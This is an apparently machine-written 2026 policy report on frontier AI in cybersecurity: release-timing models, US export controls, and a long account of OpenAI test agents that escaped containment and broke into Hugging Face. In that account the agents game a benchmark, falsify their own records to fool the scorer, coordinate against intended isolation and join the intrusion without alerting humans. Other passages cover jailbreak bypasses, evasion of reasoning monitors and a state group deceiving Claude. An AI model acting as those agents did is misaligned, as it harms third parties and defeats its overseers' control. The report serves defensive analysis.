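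| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders access, then publishes the weights with safeguards | Opportunists would do considerable harm |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes the weights at once, with safeguards that users can remove | Opportunists would do moderate harm, especially if adversaries find substitutes quickly |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes the weights at once with few safeguards | Opportunists would do very little harm |

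Removable safeguards can be worthwhile because they stop some opportunists, even though experts remove them. Commey assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders.

Each group finds substitutes at a constant rate per year, so its average wait is one divided by that rate. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average wait of 1.05 years, and 0.70 for defenders, or 1.43 years. The share still without a substitute after *t* years is

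*share still waiting = e^(−rate × t)*

After one year of withholding, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still be waiting. An earlier release would have made a difference only to those still waiting, so withholding mainly delays defenders in this case. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, the shares still waiting are 82% and 22%, and withholding mainly delays adversaries.

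Delaying defenders more can still be the right choice, because opportunists have almost no other source and a release gives them nearly the whole capability at once. The choice also depends on how much damage each group does or prevents, what people gain from using the model for other things, and the fact that nobody can recall published weights.

Withholding a model does not limit an adversary who already has an equivalent. The only reasons left for withholding it are to stop other people's misuse and to avoid an irreversible mistake, and Commey weighs these against the protection that defenders lose. After August, attackers who could run GLM-5.3 had close to an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but not of its newer, stronger models.

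Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders access first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges he allowed for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

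Controlled access's share of wins fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary rates to 12.9% in the fastest. Its share rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. In these results, the number of unskilled attackers a release would enable matters more than how quickly skilled attackers find a substitute. The argument that withholding a model is pointless because states will get the capability anyway doesn't account for the unskilled attackers.

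### When a head start is long enough

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

*chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ) × τ))*

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, *λ* is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. He starts with a *μ* of 2.5 per year, which means defenders take 146 days on average. The table applies the formula to the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement and the release of Fable 5.

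| Average time for defenders to deploy protection | Average time for adversaries to find a substitute | Chance that protection comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 146 days | 384 days (Commey's value) | 33% |
| 146 days | 130 days (about GLM-5.3's delay) | 28% |
| 73 days | 384 days | 54% |

Over such a short period, defenders gain a great deal by working twice as fast, but faster adversaries make little difference. The table treats June 9 as a full release, although Fable 5's filter blocked most of its hacking ability. Without any public release, the figure in the first row would rise to 72% and the second to 47%, so how fast other models catch up matters much more when the developer restricts its model for longer.

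Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, at random times. This fits 2026 poorly, because an open-weight release such as GLM-5.3 reaches both on the same day. The outcome then depends on who puts it to use first. In a variant with delays between release and use, Commey finds that releasing safeguarded weights at once beats a head start only if defenders are ready sooner than sophisticated adversaries. The slow patching of PHP servers suggests that many defenders would not be ready first.

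### What nobody has measured

Commey chose his values to illustrate the mechanism, and he lists six quantities needed for a real release decision. The evidence from 2026 is indirect for most of them.

| Unmeasured quantity | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers need to get a good substitute by any route | The open-weight gap, which leaves out theft and privately trained models |
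| How long different defenders need to get one they can legally use, and at what cost | Anthropic's target times for deciding on applications |
| How long it takes to get from access to tested, installed protection | Average repair times, which don't start from access to a model |
| How many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do | None |
| How much protection wider participation adds, and how the cost of attack compares with that of defence | The rise in outside reports to Project Glasswing's partners, from people whose tools are unknown |
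| How often a developer's controls block honest work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive data can stay with the defender | OpenAI's completion rates, which cover only advanced hacking requests |

The fourth row is the most troublesome because it most affects whether controlled access is the best option. It is also hard to study in advance, since these attackers do nothing until the tool is available. GLM-5.3 offers a chance to observe them, if investigators can tell which model an attacker used.

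Commey suggests recording four dates for every model: when it is announced, when hosted access begins, when its weights are published, and when each kind of user can put it to work. Kimi K3 was announced and available through hosted access on July 16, and its weights were published on July 27. The date when users could put it to work would differ between a national laboratory and a small hospital. Without that date, a developer can't show that early access led to protection.

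## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: an AI model as the attacker

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. No one had stolen the models or told them to attack the company. Most of the attackers were copies of a research model that no outside defender could use. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safeguards on those models blocked its requests.

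### What Hugging Face found

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to pick out real threats from its many daily security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They reported the attack to the police without knowing whose model was behind it.

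The attackers were AI agents, which are copies of a model that each carry out a task on a computer without supervision. According to The Decoder, they were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, from Saturday, July 11 to Monday, July 13. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody looked at the alerts for part of that weekend.

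The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. They also gained the equivalent of administrator access to a group of connected machines. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, apparently related to hacking benchmarks. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. An intruder with the same access who wanted to cause harm could have done far more damage.

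### Which models attacked, and when OpenAI noticed

OpenAI let three outside researchers from the evaluation group METR and the safety organization Redwood Research examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, but ran with reduced safeguards in the test.

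OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, the exploit-building benchmark. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Both companies first concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in how the scoring program worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

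OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The table combines the technical report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call let the test continue |
| July 5 | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service |
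| July 7 | OpenAI makes repairs and resumes its hacking tests |
| July 17 | After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | Another alert starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders nine days after they entered Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face locked them out. It already had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that an improved version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

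### When safeguards block the defenders

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to learn what the agents had done. It first submitted the records to frontier models through commercial services. The records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. It also decoded most of the instructions the agents had encrypted. Because the model ran locally, the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

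Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, though it stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. This advice is much easier to follow for a company that works with open-weight models every day than for a hospital, which may have neither the hardware to run one nor staff who know how to use it.

Even investigators working at OpenAI's offices had the same problem. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records, its cybersecurity filters interfered with their work until OpenAI gave them access without the filters.

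### Two reasons the attackers had the better model

Hugging Face had a weaker model than its attackers because OpenAI had not released its research model and the best models on the market refused to help.

| Model | Who could use it in mid-July | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | A small number of OpenAI staff | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI |
| Frontier commercial models | The public, with safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's work | The best on the market |
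| GLM-5.2 | Anyone with suitable hardware | Level with closed models from November to February, according to AISI's hacking tests |

The refusals left Hugging Face with a model whose hacking ability matched that of closed models released roughly five to eight months earlier. Those models came before the jump in exploit building that Mythos Preview brought in April.

The effect of secrecy is harder to estimate because OpenAI (2026) described the research model only as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, about eight weeks after the attack. If the research model was about as capable as Astra, secrecy put outside defenders about two months behind. In that case, the refusals set Hugging Face back further than the secrecy did.

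Neither gap seems to have mattered much here, because the job was to read records, which is easier than breaking in, and GLM-5.2 was good enough for that job. The gaps would matter more if a defender had to find and fix flaws in its systems before the attacker found them.

Vetted access can solve the refusal problem if a defender has it before an attack, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program only after the intrusion. Earlier admission would not have given Hugging Face the research model, because even approved customers could not use it.

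### How a planned attack would differ

The agents broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, and they wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts by the agents to falsify their own records, but these were meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the agents rarely tried to hide from people. A model planning an attack would have reason to behave well in tests, wait for a good moment and keep its intentions out of its written reasoning. Hugging Face caught these agents within days, but that is weak evidence about how long a careful intruder could stay hidden.

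Hugging Face also had some luck. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigation identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs, but they don't know what. The attack was much smaller by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday.

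In other ways, the test made an attack unusually likely. Some tasks had no honest solution, the agents could work for days, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses with customers. When OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. This result is reassuring about accidents of this kind, but less so about a hostile model, which might ignore the instructions.

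Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the attack shows a failure of ordinary security more than an advance in AI, because OpenAI tested a hacking model in an environment that wasn't built to contain hostile programs. He has a point about how the agents got out, but they also broke into the live network of a separate company, Hugging Face. The attack is strong evidence that AI models can carry out a long intrusion against a real company without human direction. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

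One attack cannot show how often models will do this, or whether any model would choose to attack for reasons of its own.

### A hostile model would start ahead

Developers have each new model before anyone else can use it. If a model were hostile, its offensive window could open on the first day it could act. Early access for defenders would come too late, because they get a model only after its developer has finished and tested it.

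The model would have newer abilities and the advantage of surprise. Many copies of it could also run at once and share what they learn. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face on July 11, hundreds of others switched to attacking it within hours.

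The defenders' greatest advantage is that the model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can shut it down. OpenAI began shutting down the tests five and a half hours after the alert on July 19, but in that time agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI later stopped all use of the research model and restricted access to its parameters. But a developer can stop an attack this way only if someone notices it, and a model that had already copied its parameters elsewhere could keep running.

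The developer also has the attacking model, and could in principle use it to find flaws and watch for intrusions. But if some copies have turned hostile, the copies working for the defence may side with them. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were already in contact with one another, and more than 90% of them joined it. A few refused, and none is known to have alerted a human.

A slightly older model can also be unsafe to rely on. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack, even though copies of it had taken part. They found no case of it lying to them, but could not rule out that it had misled them. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. It once described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive.

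A model from another developer may therefore be a better check, even if it is weaker. GLM-5.2 had no connection to OpenAI's agents, so it is less likely to share whatever went wrong in their training, though this does not guarantee that it is honest.

### Can more computing power make up for an older model?

Defenders as a group have far more computing power than a hostile model is likely to get, and they can run many copies of older models. No published experiment seems to have pitted a newer attacking model against a much larger number of older defending ones, and the nearest evidence is mixed.

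Extra time helped the cheaper models in XBOW's tests but not Claude Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Both results are about attacking, so the investigation of the OpenAI agents is more relevant to defence. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol in six days to examine about 1,300 very long records, most of them from the stronger research model. They could not have done this by hand in the time available. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, made many errors and missed some of the places where agents had falsified their records.

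Landolt and colleagues' game can show what extra attempts could achieve. Suppose the attacker has Mythos Preview and makes one attempt a week, so its exploit is ready on day 50 on average. The defender has only Opus 4.6 but can make several attempts at each step every week. The results below combine the formula for repeated attempts with the game's formula for the average time to ship a patch.

| Defender's attempts per week | Patch ships on average | Compared with the exploit |
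|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 92 | 43 days later |
| 2 | Day 56 | 6 days later |
| 3 | Day 44 | 6 days earlier |
| 10 | Day 29 | 20 days earlier |

Three times as many attempts are enough to put the older model ahead on average. This result depends on two generous assumptions, one of which is that the attacker can't also make more attempts. If the attacker also makes three a week, its exploit is ready on day 22, and the defender is about three weeks behind again. The hostile model at OpenAI would have been able to make more attempts, since hundreds of copies were already running at the developer's expense.

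The other assumption is that each attempt is independent. If an older model cannot recognize a certain kind of flaw, a thousand copies will probably all miss it. Suppose a system has 20 flaws that the newer model can exploit, and each has a 5% chance of being one the older model can't find, however many times it runs. The chance that defenders using the older model can find all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the attacker may need only one flaw that they can't find.

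More computing power also does little to speed up the steps that depend on people. In the game, each of the four steps takes at least a week, so a patch can't come out before day 28, no matter how many attempts are made. Users then need nine more weeks to install it.

Older models may be more useful for monitoring a new model than for trying to find flaws before it does, because a monitor can raise an alarm without being able to carry out the attack. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This would probably have stopped July's agents, which wrote down what they were doing. It would work less well against a model that had learned to keep its plans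 out of its written reasoning.

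## US government controls on release in 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use a new model and when. That month the US government began to take part in those decisions. It asked developers to show it their strongest models early, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and planned an office to speed up repairs of flaws found with AI. Faster repairs would help defenders, but the other measures could keep the newest tools from them.

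### The June 2 order

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The NSA uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A developer can request this decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out any mandatory license for releasing a model.

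Some news reports, such as PPC Land's, said the 30 days come before public release. The order places them before the release to partners, so the government's period of access can delay the defenders' head start. In the invented hospital calendar, defenders got the model on 1 March and the hospital was patched on 8 June, three days before attackers were ready. If officials had the model to themselves for the first 30 days, the hospital would be patched on 8 July, leaving an offensive window of 27 days.

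That assumes attackers get an equivalent model from a rival on a fixed date. If they are instead waiting for this developer's public release, and the review delays that too, defenders lose nothing. The government could also search for flaws during its 30 days and report them to the software's makers, who would have less to find when their access began.

### What a government can do in thirty days

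Thirty days is enough for a first evaluation, since AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release. Testing safeguards is harder. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards, yet the government learned of a new bypass within three days of the launch.

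Officials can also use the time to warn the operators of power grids and banks, though the order's confidentiality rules may limit how much they can reveal about an unreleased model. They can protect the government's own systems too. The order gave the agencies responsible for military and intelligence networks 30 days to prioritise defending those networks, and required CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. Within days, an agency can disconnect a vulnerable system or restrict who may log in to it, without waiting for a patch.

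A government cannot get most software patched in 30 days, because companies take 63 to 104 days on average to repair a vulnerability. The 30 days are more useful for deciding what to protect first.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, in any country, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, three days after their release.

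| Group | On June 12 | By July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users in all countries | Lost the model | Had it back |
| US organizations with Mythos 5 | Lost the model | Approved ones could return from June 26 |
| Other Glasswing partners with Mythos 5 | Lost the model | Some were still waiting on June 30 |
| Cisco and Dragos, two US companies | Kept the older Mythos Preview | Not affected |

The June 26 approval let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", in the company's words (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on June 30, while the company was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for its remaining partners in the US and abroad.

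The order affected allied countries. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reported that it hit South Korean agencies and companies that had only just joined Project Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join but then learned that it would not get access. It is less clear whether foreign members that already had Mythos Preview lost it. Anthropic described the order as covering only the two newer models, but the organizations known to have kept the preview are American, and the company did not explain how it was deciding who kept access.

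Losing Fable 5 affected security work less than one might expect from its number of users, because it already passed risky security requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. The partners that had Mythos 5 without those restrictions were affected most. The approved US organizations among them went without it for two weeks, and the rest for longer.

### Why Commerce acted, and what critics said

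The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

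Officials had some reason to be cautious on the evening of June 12. They knew of one bypass and could not be sure how much else it allowed. Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Withdrawing a hosted model is also reversible. But the controls lasted two and a half weeks, and comparing the Amazon results with weaker models should have taken only days.

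Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps of this kind, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Transformer could not tell whether safety was the real motive, given the administration's poor relationship with Anthropic.

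The legal basis was new as well. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for that concern, given what the models could reportedly do, but no precedent for using the rule to restrict every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

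The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed, DW reported, citing a letter that Reuters had seen.

The episode also left defenders with a stricter filter. Anthropic trained it to block the Amazon technique, which it does in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Its draft scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on how far it goes beyond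 existing tools. A shared scale might have let officials assess the technique before they acted.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Before its release, two White House offices asked the company to restrict it, the first such request to an American developer, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it gave the model to about 20 government-approved organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

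The delay did less damage than the withdrawal because nobody lost a tool they were already using. But defenders outside the small group waited 13 days for a model that, according to OpenAI, roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while generating about a third as many tokens. From June 26 to July 1, most of them could use neither company's newest model.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but opposed making it routine, because it "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders and others. OpenAI judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and the building blocks of exploits but did not produce a full working exploit chain. If that assessment was right, defenders had more to lose from the delay than attackers did.

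Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the wider launch. A White House official denied this and said that companies alone decide when to release their models. The June 2 order does leave that decision to companies. But OpenAI made its decision two weeks after Commerce had shut down a competitor's models, when refusing the administration would have been risky.

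### Gold Eagle

The order also called for a clearinghouse, a central office that collects reports of flaws and coordinates the response. The White House (2026) announced it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating as part of the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that it is meant to bring AI developers together with companies that run essential services.

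The order requires the clearinghouse to keep different groups from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the patches. These tasks are sensible, since at least four teams separately found the two PHP flaws, and Anthropic's open-source program had far more findings than people to review them. A shared list could save much of that effort.

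It is unknown whether Gold Eagle has done so. The announcement has no figures for flaws received or fixed. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in November, so the clearinghouse evidently had not solved the shortage of people to write patches.

Collecting so many unfixed flaws in one place makes the clearinghouse a target for thieves. In setting it up, the Treasury must consult the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. The order doesn't bar agencies from using a reported flaw before the software's maker has fixed it, so foreign software makers may hesitate to take part.

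The order also instructed CISA to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This could more directly help these smaller organizations, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs had trouble reaching.

### Countries that depend on American decisions

The June withdrawal gave other governments a reason to worry about their own defences. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that a country can end up with weaker tools than its attackers. Frontier models are becoming useful for defending networks, and nearly all of them come from the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the computing power used to build and run them. Either government can cut off foreign users within days. Attackers can still use open-weight models, get around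 the safeguards on closed ones, or open commercial accounts under false pretences.

They support the last point with a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly thirty organizations after telling it the work was defensive testing. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the break-in attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes made up results, so the operators had to check them. Still, the operators were using an ordinary commercial service, and restrictions by nationality are hard to enforce on individual accounts.

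Commey's model of substitutes offers a rough way to see what an export order changes. If attackers and defenders find substitutes independently at constant rates, then

*chance that an attacker gets one first = attacker's rate / (attacker's rate + defender's rate)*

With Commey's starting values of 0.95 per year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, the chance that attackers come first is 58%. If an export order halved the rate for defenders abroad and left attackers unaffected, that chance would rise to 73%. The halving is made up for this example, and Commey's values are also only illustrative.

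The argument is weaker where both sides rely on open-weight models, because a foreign defender can download the same model as a foreign criminal. The danger is greatest when the attacker has something the defender cannot get, such as a stolen account or a model that a hostile state trained privately. A defender may also lack the hardware to run an open-weight model, or find the model too weak. In July, for example, Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

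Nineteen days without Fable 5 probably did little harm to any country's security. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most of the danger is still to come, since most break-ins still exploit basic failings. Mosk found a gap between Anthropic's partners and Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from its models. That gap gives some idea of how many flaws might go undiscovered during a longer exclusion.

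Most countries cannot realistically build a national frontier model. The cost of a final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and a typical cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster draws 130 to 180 megawatts, while the national supercomputer in Britain, which has strong AI research, draws about 5. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store the weights of open models, build enough capacity to run them (for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars), and regularly practise switching to them. They also want allies to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria and advance notice.

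They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries its GPS signal, so Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance. They expect unreliable access to AI to lead countries to build their own systems in the same way. They also doubt that the June shutdown was a one-off, because governments tend to reuse powers that have worked once. However, American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to resist another shutdown.

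Ten days after the withdrawal, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026) that frontier models would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They advised organizations to install patches faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace software that no longer gets updates and use AI in their own defence. Two American agencies signed the statement while their government's controls were still keeping its allies from two of the best models. However, most of the advice doesn't require a frontier model, and older models were still available.

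Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also signed. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC believes AI can make networks safer overall if defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers do. Horne expects AI to first expose organizations that have neglected the basics. In March the NCSC reported that, within eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt. It also found that the attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Britain's most urgent work is therefore patching and monitoring, which no foreign government can stop. But the NCSC's longer-term hopes depend on access to models that come mainly from American companies.

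### The case for controls

Controls make sense if they delay hostile states more than they delay defenders. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials believed that a staggered launch would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could use the model. This is useful because an agency that knows what a new model can do may recognize an attack made with it, and can decide which of its own systems to protect first.

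Limiting access also slows copying. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that companies in China were training their own models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. A company can only do this with a model it can use, so delaying a release prevents copying only until the model comes out. The delay for GPT-5.6 was 13 days.

Chip controls work more slowly, but their effect lasts longer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A developer with fewer chips takes longer to catch up with the leading model. Having fewer chips also limits how many copies of a large model an attacker can run, even if the weights are free to download. Unlike the June order, chip controls don't take a model away from a Canadian hospital that already uses it.

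These controls have only a temporary effect, because training methods keep improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. A rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power would therefore need about 16 months of such progress to reach the leader's present level, or less if it also got better chips. That is still far longer than a government review could delay a release.

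In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a single rule covering both AI models and chips. It restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models and capped chip sales to most countries, exempting 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main parts took effect. Allies could learn in advance from the rule how they would be treated, but not from the letter of June 2026.

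Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American models may slow American companies and help their Chinese competitors sell more abroad. That would be a particular problem for security, because a foreign defender who switches to a Chinese open-weight model also strengthens the market for models that attackers can use without supervision. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported in August that the framework leaves out open models, and a voluntary agreement was unlikely to bind Chinese developers anyway.

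### What is still secret

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank considers the framework voluntary in name only.

The threshold for a covered model is classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models the government has reviewed or how much better at hacking a model has to be before the 30 days apply. They also don't know how officials choose trusted partners, whether foreign organizations can qualify, or what happens to a developer that declines to take part. They don't know what agencies may do with a model while they have it, beyond evaluating it.

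It is also unclear whether a model needs a new review when its developer improves it after training. Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology policy, argues that any trigger for review should cover such changes, because further training can greatly change a model's abilities with little computing power. Mythos Preview became noticeably better at hacking between two versions in the spring.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since hostile states could learn from a published threshold how well US agencies can measure hacking ability. It is harder to justify keeping the rules for choosing partners secret. A software maker that knew it would be on the list could have reviewers and engineers ready on the first day, which matters when the head start lasts only a few weeks.

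## Cryptographic weaknesses found by unreleased models

The flaws in the earlier cases were mistakes in particular programs, which patches could fix. In late 2026, unreleased AI models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. Even a carefully written program is exposed if it uses a weak encryption method, and replacing a method across the internet can take years.

On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption methods that are still coming into use. In a separate announcement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in methods that protect the internet today, but the companies kept the details secret.

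### What public-key cryptography protects

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact communicate privately over a network where others can listen. Each computer has a pair of matching numbers, called keys, and publishes one while keeping the other secret. In key exchange, the computers use these keys to agree on a code for the rest of their conversation. They also use them for digital signatures, which prove that a website is genuine or that a software update came from its maker. An attacker who could calculate the secret key from the public one could read the conversation or impersonate the website.

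The system is safe only while that calculation takes too long. RSA, the first practical method, dates from 1978 and relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which came later, relies on a different problem and needs shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both, but nobody has built one. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and uses problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

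### Why replacing a method takes years

Mozilla can patch Firefox on its own, but a new encryption method works only if the computers at both ends of a connection support it. Browsers, servers, phones and industrial equipment therefore all have to change. For signatures, every computer must also stop accepting the old method, or an attacker can still forge signatures with it after all honest users have switched.

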